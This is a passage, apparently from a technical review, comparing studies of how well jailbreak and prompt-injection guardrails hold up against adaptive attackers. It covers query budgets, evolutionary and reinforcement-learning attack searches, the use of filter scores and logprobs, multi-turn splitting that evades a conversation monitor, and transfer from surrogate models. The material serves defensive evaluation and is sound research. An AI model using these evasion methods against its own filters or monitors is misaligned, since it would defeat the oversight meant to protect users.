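CASCADE is unusually explicit about the query budget. Luo and Han sorted the attacks into five groups and set the number of queries each group could use on a harmful request at 5, 5, 15, 36 and 80. A request counted as jailbroken if any attempt within the budget succeeded. As a baseline, they also repeated each harmful request without an attack. Across six undefended models, this baseline succeeded on an average of 23% of requests with five tries and 37% with 80. On Vicuna, an early open model, it rose from 58% to 98%. A success rate would therefore be hard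 to interpret without its query budget, even for an attacker who only repeats the request.

The study then tested guardrails against five attacks from four of the five groups, the top performers on undefended models. Prompt Guard, a small input classifier from Meta, reduced their success by an average of 54%. Llama Guard, a larger Meta classifier applied to the model's output, reduced it by 67%. The most protective of the recommended combinations, which uses two input filters, a safety reminder added to the prompt and three output filters, reduced attack success by 97.4%, but scores for the quality of ordinary answers fell by 9.2%.

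The combination also did well on two newer models with a mostly different list of harmful requests. None of the five attacks succeeded on GPT-5.4-mini, and attack success on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell by 96.3%. This is good evidence that the protection carries over to other models and requests. Because the tests used the same five attacks, they provide little evidence about how it would handle others.

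Luo and Han note that choosing attacks by testing them on undefended models may miss those that target a particular guardrail, but they considered the alternatives worse. Attacks chosen to beat particular guardrails could look cherry-picked, and running every attack against every guardrail would have taken too many resources. Both concerns are reasonable in a study that aims to rank guardrails fairly, but a fair ranking doesn't require a realistic attacker. The 97.4% measures how the combination fares against five attacks that nobody had adjusted to it.

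Luo and Han also exclude the most advanced commercial models. Pilot attacks on these models almost never succeeded, which left little for a guardrail to improve. They add that providers may tighten the filters on accounts with repeated violations, so results could change from one run to the next. Such tightening is part of the provider's defense, and a study of separate messages leaves it out.

### The August 2026 audit of input-side guardrails

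In Pratap and colleagues' evaluation, the attacker sees only replies, does not know which guardrail is in place and does not adapt to it. The researchers collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. They ran the prompts on six publicly downloadable models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

The 2019 guide on image defenses advised against studying attackers who don't know about the defense. The auditors study them anyway, reasoning that if a guardrail's assumptions fail against ordinary prompts already in circulation, claims about its strength against cleverer ones can't make up for that failure.

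For each guardrail, the auditors identified the assumption it depends on and recorded, before looking at the data, what results they would expect if the assumption were false. The table gives average success rates over the six models for the five guardrails tested on single messages.

| Guardrail | What it does | What it assumes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies of the prompt and takes a vote | A few changed characters break the attack | 15.2% |
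| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and filters what remains | The attack is a short string at the end | 13.2% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewords the prompt seven times and takes a vote | Rewording breaks the attack | 16.0% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides words in seven copies, has the model fill them in and takes a vote | Filling in the gaps removes the attack | 10.7% |
| Perplexity filtering | Blocks improbable text | Attacks look improbable | 11.5% |

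All five assumptions suit one type of attack, in which a program searches for a string of odd characters to append to a harmful request. The prompts in the audit were mostly fluent text that relied on its meaning for the attack, so there was no odd string to disturb, delete or detect.

SmoothLLM illustrates how a mathematical guarantee can hold and still give no protection. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that random changes to one copy break the attack. With $N$ copies and a majority vote, the guardrail succeeds with probability

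$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

For ten copies, this is 99.4% when $\alpha = 0.8$ and 0.2% when $\alpha = 0.1$. The vote amplifies the copies' usual outcome, so it helps only if the changes usually break the attack. They do when the attack depends on a fragile string. SmoothLLM reports success rates below 1% for such an attack after changing 10% of the characters. The changes are less likely to break an attack written in fluent prose, because a few typos do not alter its meaning.

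Erase-and-Check has a different kind of guarantee. If an attacker appends at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request, the guardrail will detect the result at least as reliably as its filter detects the bare request, because one of the deletions removes exactly the appended part. When the attack runs through the whole text, no deletion produces the bare request, so the auditors predicted that deleting more would make no difference. The success rate was 13.16% whether the guardrail could delete 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

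Perplexity filtering failed most clearly. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, and about 90% of the machine-made strings in the original study scored above 1,000. In the audit, the perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records covering five thresholds and let 346 successful jailbreaks through. This result confirms the warning from the filter's developers that it would fail on prompts written by people.

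The evidence that some guardrails make models less safe is weaker. SmoothLLM raised the success rate on one model, Phi-4, from 24% to 38%, and the auditors attribute the increase to the guardrail ($p \approx 0.03$), but they compared 30 pairs of model and guardrail without correcting for multiple comparisons. Erase-and-Check can only block prompts, so it can't make a model answer a request it would have refused, yet the success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% with it in place. An increase of that size may therefore come from random variation between runs or errors by the automated judge, and the increase on Phi-4 is only slightly larger.

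Four of the six models also refused all 100 single-message prompts with no guardrail in place. Almost all the successful attacks were on Phi-4 and Granite 4.1, so the average rates in the table mostly reflect those two models. The audit's case against the assumptions therefore depends more on the detector that flagged nothing and the irrelevant deletions than on small differences in average success.

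The sixth guardrail monitors a conversation and can stop it after any turn. Its developers had reported a 93% success rate for it on their own benchmark. They had not specified how to add up evidence across turns, so the auditors supplied a standard rule. Each turn $i$ receives a score $\ell_i$, which is positive if the turn looks more like part of an attack than like ordinary conversation, and the running total is

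$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1} + \ell_i).$$

The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. If an attacker divides a harmful task into steps that each look harmless, the scores stay near or below zero, so the total never builds up.

The auditors ran 6,000 four-turn conversations of this kind. The attack succeeded in 42% of them, and the monitor flagged only 12% of the successful attacks. The attack succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 76% of the time, although the model had refused every single-message prompt. Single-message results therefore can't be assumed to hold for conversations.

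Some of the monitor's failure may be due to the auditors' version of it. Half of the conversations used a simple keyword scorer and half used a language model, and the published figures combine the two. The auditors also report a 15% false-alarm rate, but they calculated it on conversations in which the attack failed. An alarm in such a conversation may well be correct, so the rate does not measure how often the monitor would interrupt an innocent user.

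### The same guardrail in four evaluations

Several of these works report results for SmoothLLM, and the results differ widely. Its developers reported attack success below 1% against appended strings. The audit found no useful effect against fluent prompts. Yin and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 0.4%, the lowest in their comparison, but their version also refused 96% of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues found that it barely changed how often most models answered plain unsafe questions, with a drop from 18.1% to 16.5% on one model. They classed its tendency to refuse harmless requests as negligible.

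The choice of attacks explains part of this difference, because a method that works by breaking up odd strings doesn't help when the input is a plain question or a fluent story. But the choice of attacks can't explain why one group saw almost every harmless request refused and another saw hardly any effect. The two groups used different models, test questions and judges, and probably different configurations of SmoothLLM. It is therefore hard to apply one paper's figure for a named guardrail to another paper's setup, even when both describe the attacker as black-box.

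### What the 2026 survey includes and leaves out

Xu and colleagues define their attackers more broadly than the other five works, including both white-box attackers and black-box attackers, who can revise their prompts after a refusal and may practise on a surrogate model of their own. The survey excludes attackers who can see the training data, fine-tune the model or write the beginning of its reply, because its aim is to study weaknesses in the model's own behavior rather than the effects of outside manipulation. These exclusions matter little for a model behind a company's chat page, but they leave out things an attacker can easily do to a model that anyone can download.

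The scope is also limited to jailbreaks by prompt, which leaves out prompt injection. Luo and Han set the same limit, and Yin and colleagues explicitly exclude instructions hidden in retrieved documents, tools or agent environments. A company can't learn from these results how its guardrails would handle a malicious web page or email.

The survey's own experiments cover guardrails that the other studies mostly omit. Xu and colleagues tested five guardrails on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They report the defense success rate, which is the proportional fall in the attack success rate. If attacks succeed 80% of the time without a guardrail and 20% with it, the defense success rate is 75%.

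The best performer was Hidden State Guard, which reads a model's internal signals and blocks prompts that produce suspicious patterns. On both Mistral and Llama, it cut the success rates of 11 of the 13 attacks by at least 96%. The exceptions were an attack that uses several languages and the only multi-turn attack in the test. Without a defense, the multi-turn attack succeeded 76% of the time on Mistral and 68% on Llama. Hidden State Guard cut those rates by 32% and 46%, so about half of the attempts on Mistral and more than a third on Llama would still get through.

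Circuit Breaker, a form of safety training, gave more even protection but rarely stopped an attack completely. The effect of Self-Reminder, a defensive prompt, depended heavily on the underlying model. It reduced the success of one attack by 96% on Llama and by 16% on Mistral. Llama Guard stopped some attacks on Llama entirely and had no effect on two others. An attacker who could try all 13 attacks would settle on the ones that each guardrail handles worst.

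The 96% figure comes from a test in which attackers could revise their prompts in response to the system's replies but did not try to hide from the monitor. Xu and colleagues call for further tests of internal monitors against attackers who target the internal signals themselves.

Their survey also shows how the literature records threat models. The table of attacks lists the access each attack needs and whether it uses feedback from the target. The table of 20 defenses lists the access the defender needs, how much computation the defense takes, and whether it requires extra training. It has no column for what the attacker knows about the defense, or for how many attempts the attacker had when the defense's developers tested it.

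## The 2025 re-test of twelve published defenses

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations published adaptive attacks on twelve guardrails. Most of the guardrails' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks achieved rates above 90% against most of the twelve. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Two of the researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had worked on the re-evaluations of image defenses and made much the same complaint about guardrails. Developers were testing them on static attack sets, or with weak automated searches that weren't designed for the guardrail being tested.

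### The guardrails and the attackers

The twelve defenses are recent guardrails of four kinds. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO are defensive prompts. Spotlighting marks outside text as data, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text, and RPO adds wording optimized to make jailbreaks fail. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model itself, the first to resist jailbreaks and the other two to resist injections. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. DataSentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

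Nasr and colleagues left out guardrails such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside text. Hidden instructions can't alter a plan that already exists, so the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such guardrails suit a limited range of tasks and make agents noticeably less useful.

The paper considers attackers with three levels of access: the model's parameters and gradients, its output scores, or only its replies. In each case it assumes ample computing power. The attacks were of four kinds:

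- A gradient search uses the parameters to calculate which changes to a text bring the attacker's goal closer (the researchers used it only on RPO).
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model by rewarding attempts that come closer to the goal.
- An evolutionary search keeps a pool of earlier attempts and has a language model revise the promising ones, for up to 800 attempts per case.
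- People attack by hand, in this study as contestants for prize money.

### Results with and without each guardrail

The evolutionary search ran on 80 AgentDojo cases, in which an agent handles email, travel or workplace chat and the attacker controls something it reads. The table compares this search with the benchmark's own static attack. The underlying model is Gemini 2.5 Pro except in the last two rows, because MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

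| Family | Guardrail | Static attack | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Defensive prompt | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Defensive prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Filter | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
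| – | None (Llama 3.3 70B) | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the full benchmark. The search succeeded 89% of the time against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The re-test used reinforcement learning to attack RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and DataSentinel on other tests. These attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and in every case tried against StruQ.

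The rows without a guardrail help separate the guardrail's effect from the model's. With Spotlighting, the static attack's success rate was as low as 1%, but that was on MetaSecAlign, where the rate was only 5% without it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely affected even the static attack.

PIGuard did best against the search, but the agent it protected completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a guardrail. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would resist the search even this well if tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate.

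On GPT-5 Mini, a newer model, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a guardrail. The search succeeded 75% of the time with no guardrail, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defensive prompts offer no improvement over the undefended model. That fits the results on Gemini and Llama, but the drop from 75% to 47% on GPT-5 Mini, over 80 cases, is larger than sampling error would normally produce. Chance may still explain part of the drop, because the search's results varied a good deal between runs. The researchers expect that a larger budget would also bring high success rates on GPT-5 Mini.

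### The human competition

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a guardrail, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked.

The competition and the evolutionary search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the contestants, because it counts the combined successes of up to several hundred people against a single run of the search. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A skilled person and the 2025 search were therefore about equally effective, and the crowd's advantage came at least partly from the number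 of different people trying.

The competition also produced success rates per submission, but these are hard to interpret. There were prizes for the shortest successful attack, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions, and different people put different amounts of effort into each challenge. With Prompt Sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% of submissions worked, but that was enough for the attackers to win the challenge. With PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% worked, compared with 9.3% without a guardrail, but this difference doesn't show that PromptGuard helped the attackers.

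### Judges that attackers can fool

A search that tries to satisfy an automated judge may learn to exploit the judge's errors. Nasr and colleagues saw this with StruQ, where the attacking model earned high scores by exploiting a general habit of language models, which revealed nothing about the guardrail. AgentDojo's automatic check, which looks at what the agent did, also made mistakes in the competition, and human referees had to settle appeals.

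*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on training models to resist injections, measured such errors on one benchmark. The benchmark's official rule counts an attack as successful if a particular word appears in the reply. The researchers read 1,024 replies and found 67 that the rule had wrongly counted as successes, often because the word was part of a longer one, as "cat" is in "indicate". They then replaced the rule with nine verdicts from three language models, counting a success only when all nine agreed, and found no errors on the same replies.

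A judge's small error rate matters more in adaptive tests than in static ones. Suppose a judge marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time. A test with one attempt per case would overstate the success rate by at most one percentage point. With 800 attempts per case, the chance of at least one false success is $1 - 0.99^{800}$, or more than 99.9%, so the guardrail would appear broken in nearly every case even if it never failed. Real errors are not independent, but a search that stops at the first reported success will still tend to find them. The hand checks by Nasr and colleagues are therefore essential to their evidence.

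### Access, compute and comparability

The attackers in the re-test had information that many real attackers lack. When the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score and verdict after each attempt. Someone attacking a company's product would usually see only whether the request went through. The reinforcement-learning attacks on Circuit Breakers and StruQ also used the probabilities the model assigned to the desired output. The 90% figures for filters and the 100% for Circuit Breakers therefore apply to grey-box attackers.

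Contestants in the competition produced hundreds of successful attacks across the filters without seeing any scores, so the claim that people can get past these filters does not depend on the scores. It is not known how often the automated search would have succeeded without them.

The re-test assumed an attacker with ample computing power, but one with a modest budget could have produced most of the AgentDojo results. The search could make 800 attempts per case but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Half of its successes against MetaSecAlign came within 37 attempts, and half of those against Spotlighting on Gemini came within 14. The original code was never released, but Chen and colleagues rebuilt the search and published a version that uses cheaper models. It can make all 800 attempts on all 80 cases for less than $200.

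Readers can't use the success rates to rank the twelve guardrails, because the attacks, the tasks and the underlying models differed. The 100% for Circuit Breakers comes from reinforcement learning on harmful requests, while the 71% for PIGuard comes from an evolutionary search on hidden instructions.

The re-test also combined two kinds of attacker that researchers call adaptive. *PIPETTE*, a 2026 paper on testing agents, uses "defense-adaptive" for attackers who know how the guardrail works and "iterative-adaptive" for those who refine their attack through repeated queries. In the reinforcement-learning attacks, the attacking model received the methods section of the paper that described the guardrail. The evolutionary search relied mainly on feedback from its own attempts, and it also ran on undefended models. Its success against so many guardrails suggests that refining an attack through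 repeated queries was often enough to defeat them.

The main conclusion holds despite these points. For every guardrail tested on AgentDojo, a low success rate for the benchmark's static attack did not predict a low rate for an attacker who could revise the attack. Each of the twelve guardrails also failed against at least one attacker within the paper's threat model. These results don't show that guardrails are useless. The researchers regard filters as a practical way to stop unsophisticated attacks, and a test of twelve hand-picked guardrails can't establish how others would perform, especially the type the study left out.

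### The study of eight injection guardrails

A smaller study from earlier in 2025 reached a similar result with a different attacker. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight guardrails: three detectors, three defensive prompts, a step that paraphrases outside text, and additional training. Their attacker had white-box access to both the agent and the guardrail. They used 100 injection cases and agents built on two small open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B. The attacks succeeded more than half the time against every guardrail on every agent it applied to.

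One comparison in this study isolates the effect of adapting attacks to the guardrail. The researchers optimized one set of attacks against an agent with no guardrail and another set against the agent and its guardrail together, then ran both against the guarded agent. With a perplexity filter on the Vicuna agent, the unadapted attacks succeeded 24% of the time and the adapted ones 76%. With paraphrasing on the Llama agent, the rates were 8% and 54%. Both sets came from automated optimization, so the difference can't be explained by handwritten prompts being weaker than automated search.

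This study and the later one both tested Protect AI's trained detector. In the earlier study, it caught 61% of the original injections on each agent, but only 1% of adapted attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent. A different group defeated the same detector in the later study, using different attackers, agents and benchmarks.

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test black-box or grey-box attackers or combinations of guardrails. They also optimized their attacks only for the agent's first action. Against the Vicuna agent, the attacks succeeded in an average of 90% of cases that needed one harmful action, but only 68% of those that required the agent to fetch private data and then send it. A better attack might have closed that gap, so the reported rates probably understate what a white-box attacker could do.

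### Guardrails published since the re-test

Two of MetaSecAlign's developers, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, responded with a new training method in *SecPO*. Their co-authors include Chawin Sitawarin, who had written the evolutionary search for the re-test. They first confirmed that the MetaSecAlign method also failed on a newer model, Qwen3.6 27B. With 800 attempts per case, the search succeeded in 65 of 80 AgentDojo cases on the undefended model, 63 after MetaSecAlign training, and 7 after training with the new method.

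MetaSecAlign was trained on simple injections written in advance. Chen and colleagues instead used adversarial training, as in the most durable image defenses. For each training example, a search made 240 attempts to find an injection that worked on the current version of the model, and they then trained the model on the best one. They did this on a small Llama model and reused the resulting injections to train the larger Qwen model.

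They also changed what the training rewards. Each example contains an input with an injection, $x_{\text{inj}}$, the same input without it, $x_{\text{clean}}$, a good answer $y_w$ that ignores the injection and a bad answer $y_l$ that obeys it. For any answer $y$, let

$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{inj}}) - \log \pi_{\text{undef}}(y \mid x_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_{\text{undef}}$ those of the undefended model. Training widens the gap between $r(y_w)$ and $r(y_l)$ by minimizing $-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_w) - r(y_l)]\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. MetaSecAlign's formula is the same except that the undefended model also reads $x_{\text{inj}}$. It therefore compares the new model with an undefended model that is reading the injection and often obeying it. A slight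 preference for the good answer is already a large improvement on that, so the pressure to improve fades early. The undefended model reading a clean input almost never gives the bad answer, which makes it a stricter standard.

Both changes made the search less successful. On a benchmark of instruction-following tasks, it succeeded against the Qwen model 93.7% of the time with MetaSecAlign's method, 60.9% with the stronger training injections, and 13.3% when the new formula was added. The average score on six tests of ordinary ability hardly changed. The training attack differed from the three adaptive attacks used for testing, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to resist one search.

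This is much better evidence than a static test, although none of the three attacks was tailored to the new method. The developers warn that stronger attacks may defeat it. They also assume the agent always knows which text is untrusted, and they trained and tested the Qwen model with reasoning switched off.

The same paper shows how much a guardrail's measured strength can depend on the choice of adaptive attack. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 9.0% of the time against *SecOPD* (2026), an earlier method from the same group, compared with 94.0% against MetaSecAlign and 97.9% against an undefended model. The evolutionary search that Chen and colleagues ran on SecOPD succeeded 86.7% of the time, so a developer who had run only the first attack would have overestimated the guardrail's strength. The difference reflects the budget as well as the method, because the trained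 attacker had ten attempts per case and the search had 800.

A similar problem affects AttriGuard, which checks an agent's actions instead of its input. Before the agent uses a tool, AttriGuard reruns the step with the outside text rewritten to remove anything that resembles a command. If the agent no longer proposes the action, AttriGuard treats the outside text as the cause and blocks the action. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *AttriGuard* with their own version of the evolutionary search, which received a description of the guardrail and its internal decisions. With up to 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases, the search succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5 and 9.8% on Llama 3.3. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini made no difference.

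However, the same search succeeded only 25% of the time against MetaSecAlign, compared with 96% in the original re-test. The smaller budget can't explain most of that gap, since the original search usually needed far fewer than 200 attempts. The choice of cases and the details of the search are more likely causes. AttriGuard did much better than the other guardrails in the same test, but a search that missed most of MetaSecAlign's known failures may have missed many of AttriGuard's too.

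Other work from 2026 has found similar results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones against every type of guardrail it compares. Newer models also still fail more often against stronger attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks limited to 150 queries and 66% of attacks at the full budget.

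Guardrails that work outside the model may be an exception. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine configurations meant to keep secrets. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user saw it, and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But a program can recognize a known secret far more easily than harmful advice.

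The 2025 re-test skipped guardrails like CaMeL. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing them against an attacker who knows the rules that restrict the agent's actions. The attacker may optimize the injected text, disguise where a text came from, or try to persuade the user to approve a harmful action.

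## What the attacker can see: weights, scores or only replies

In the 2025 re-test, the search that attacked filters received their confidence scores, which users of a commercial product rarely see. A single label such as "black-box" can't describe these differences in access, because the parts of one system often reveal different amounts of information. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study of layered filters, therefore describes access in two ways. The first is how much the attacker sees of each component, from its parameters down to a yes-or-no answer. The second is whether the attacker can query the components separately, can only tell which of them blocked a request, or must treat them as a single unit.

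### Parameters, gradients and internal signals

An attacker who has a component's weights can run it as often as they like, unseen by the company that uses it, and measure everything about it, including its scores, gradients and activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). Developers grant this access when they publish a model's weights, as Meta does with Llama, Alibaba with Qwen and Google with Gemma.

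Developers publish filters too. Three of the four filters in the re-test are small classifiers that anyone can download, and only Google's Model Armor is proprietary. If the example assistant used one of the three as its input filter, everyone would have white-box access to that filter, even though the main model is closed. An attacker could test wording on their own copy until it passed, and the company would see only the finished attempt. The attacker would still not have white-box access to the whole system, and the wording would also have to work on the main model and get past the output filter.

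Access to activations matters most when the guardrail reads them, as Hidden State Guard does in the 2026 survey. Hosted services normally keep activations private, so an attacker who can see them almost always has the weights too. That attacker can check in advance whether a prompt would set off the monitor. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers evaded such monitors. An attacker facing a closed model has to infer what the monitor detects from which requests it blocks.

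### Token probabilities and filter scores

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. Some providers return these probabilities, usually as logarithms ("logprobs"), through their API, the interface that lets other programs use the model. An attacker can use them to measure progress that does not yet show in the replies. Suppose a harmful opening has a probability of 0.001%, and a change to the prompt raises it to 0.01%. An attacker who sees probabilities can detect the improvement with two requests. With only the replies, the attacker would need 100,000 replies on average to see that opening once before the change, and 10,000 after it.

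Filter scores help an attacker in the same way. If the example assistant's input filter has a threshold of 0.8, it blocks both a message that scores 0.97 and a revised version that scores 0.85. Only an attacker who sees the scores knows that the revision brought the message closer to passing.

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) showed in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that token probabilities once made an automated search for jailbreaks easier, but that attackers could manage without them. A search guided by token probabilities succeeded 100% of the time, as judged by GPT-4, on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and a range of open models, including one that its developers had trained to resist a gradient attack. Claude models exposed no probabilities, but the researchers also reached 100% on them, either by transferring attacks from other models or by using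 an option that let users write the start of a reply.

Providers have since withdrawn much of this access. Google introduced log probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. That month, Dong (2025) recommended them to developers in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* as a way to understand the model's choices. They later disappeared from newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that log probabilities still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a reply described their absence from the Gemini 3 models as intended.

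According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can't request log probabilities unless they turn off the model's reasoning. They can't turn it off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so those three can apparently still return log probabilities. Anthropic offers an interface compatible with OpenAI's software, but its log probability field is always empty.

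Anthropic has also blocked the other method that the 2025 study used on Claude, which was to supply the start of the model's reply. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message Batch*, such requests return an error on models that do not support them. These models include Claude 4.6 and later, according to a changelog from the software vendor Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

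The 100% figures for closed models therefore apply to attackers with access that most current flagship models no longer give. Users of open models can still compute any probability themselves.

### Replies and refusals

Anyone who can use a chat page sees complete replies. An attacker can tell from them whether the model refused, gave a vague answer or gave a useful one. When a filter replaces the reply with a stock refusal, the attacker learns only that something blocked the request.

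Some services reveal more than the text of a reply. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier interrupts a reply, the Claude API returns the stop reason "refusal" with a category and an explanation. Developers need such a signal to handle the interruption, for example by sending the request to another model, but an attacker can use it to tell whether the classifier intervened or the model itself refused. McKenzie and colleagues reported in 2025 that the API for Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request, and that attackers could work this out for GPT-5 by comparing successive queries.

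Researchers tested how much it helps an attacker to see which component blocked each attempt, using an open model with an input filter and an output filter. The filters stopped all three general-purpose attacks on a set of especially dangerous requests, at thresholds that also refused 15% of harmless requests. An attack designed for layered filters succeeded on 71% of the dangerous requests when the attacker could see which component had blocked each attempt. It succeeded on 33% when the researchers developed it on a substitute set of filters, though they used the real filters to select the best candidates.

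McKenzie and colleagues advise companies to make all refusals look alike, although this would make it harder for developers to learn why their application had failed. They also suggest running each request through every stage, even after one has flagged it, so that the response time does not reveal where the block occurred. The company would then pay to generate replies that nobody reads.

### Injectors who see no reply

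An attacker who plants instructions in a web page or an email may get no reply. If the instructions tell an agent to email the attacker, receiving that email shows that the injection worked. If nothing arrives, the attacker can't tell whether a filter blocked the text, the model ignored it or no agent ever read it.

How much this limits the attacker depends on whether they can practise elsewhere. If the target is a public assistant, they can practise on their own account and get as much feedback as a jailbreaker does. If the target is an agent that a company uses only internally, they have to practise on a similar system and hope the result carries over.

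None of the injection studies described so far tested an attacker who revised an attack without feedback from the target. The contestants in the 2025 competition came closest. They succeeded with limited information, as Nasr and colleagues stress, but they could watch the agent act. The static attacks on AgentDojo roughly show what an injector can do with a public attack and no practice. They succeeded 30% of the time on an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro and never on GPT-5 Mini.

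### Transfer from surrogate models

An attacker who faces a closed model can develop a prompt on an open model, called the surrogate, and then send it to the target. If the prompt also works on the target, the attack is said to transfer. A black-box attacker can therefore use gradients and scores from the surrogate, even though closed weights limit what the attacker can measure on the target. A test that allows only trial and error on the target leaves out some of the attacks available to a black-box attacker.

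Measured transfer rates range from almost zero to more than 80%. The table gives examples from *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) and from three papers on attacks: *TAO-Attack* (2026), *JailBound* (2026) and *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

| Work | Surrogate | Target | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
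| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen3 8B | 15% |
| *TAO-Attack* | Vicuna 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.2 11B | 24% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | 56.5% |
| *Attention-Guided Reward*, gradient search | Qwen3 8B | o4-mini | 2% |
| *Attention-Guided Reward*, best method | Qwen3 8B | o4-mini | 64% |

The last two rows have the same surrogate and the same target, OpenAI's o4-mini, and differ only in the attack. The gap was just as wide on Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.7% against 71.3%). A low transfer rate may therefore reflect a poor attack, so it is weak evidence that the target is safe.

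An attack's success also depends on the target model. The attack in *TAO-Attack* that succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. *JailBound*, from November 2026, found the lowest transfer rates on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Further optimizing an attack on the surrogate does not always make it more successful on the target. In the experiment by Ehghaghi and colleagues, the gradient search succeeded on 99% of requests on the small surrogate, but success on the target rose quickly and then levelled off at 15%. (The paper identifies the surrogate as Qwen2.5 0.5B in its results but as Tulu 3 8B in its description of the set-up.) An attack may come to depend on quirks of the surrogate that the target lacks. In *JailBound*, the prompts tuned most aggressively to the surrogate succeeded 48.4% of the time on Qwen2.5 32B, compared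 with 64.6% for a group tuned less aggressively.

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that attacks developed on stronger open models often work on smaller ones, but less often the other way round. The 15% from a very small surrogate fits this pattern. Size is only part of the explanation, though, because the 56.5% in *JailBound* was for a target with more than twice as many parameters as the surrogate.

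Researchers also calculate transfer rates differently. Suppose an attacker prepares one prompt for each of 100 harmful requests, 50 of the prompts work on the surrogate, and 25 of those 50 also work on the target. The transfer rate is 50% if the researchers divide by the number of prompts that worked on the surrogate, and 25% if they divide by the total number of requests.

### Why some attacks transfer

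In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for a way to predict whether a jailbreak would transfer from one model to another. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models, sampled ten replies to each prompt, and had a language model score each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. They measured a prompt's strength on a model by its average score over the ten replies, and counted it as a success on the target model if its best reply scored at least 0.5.

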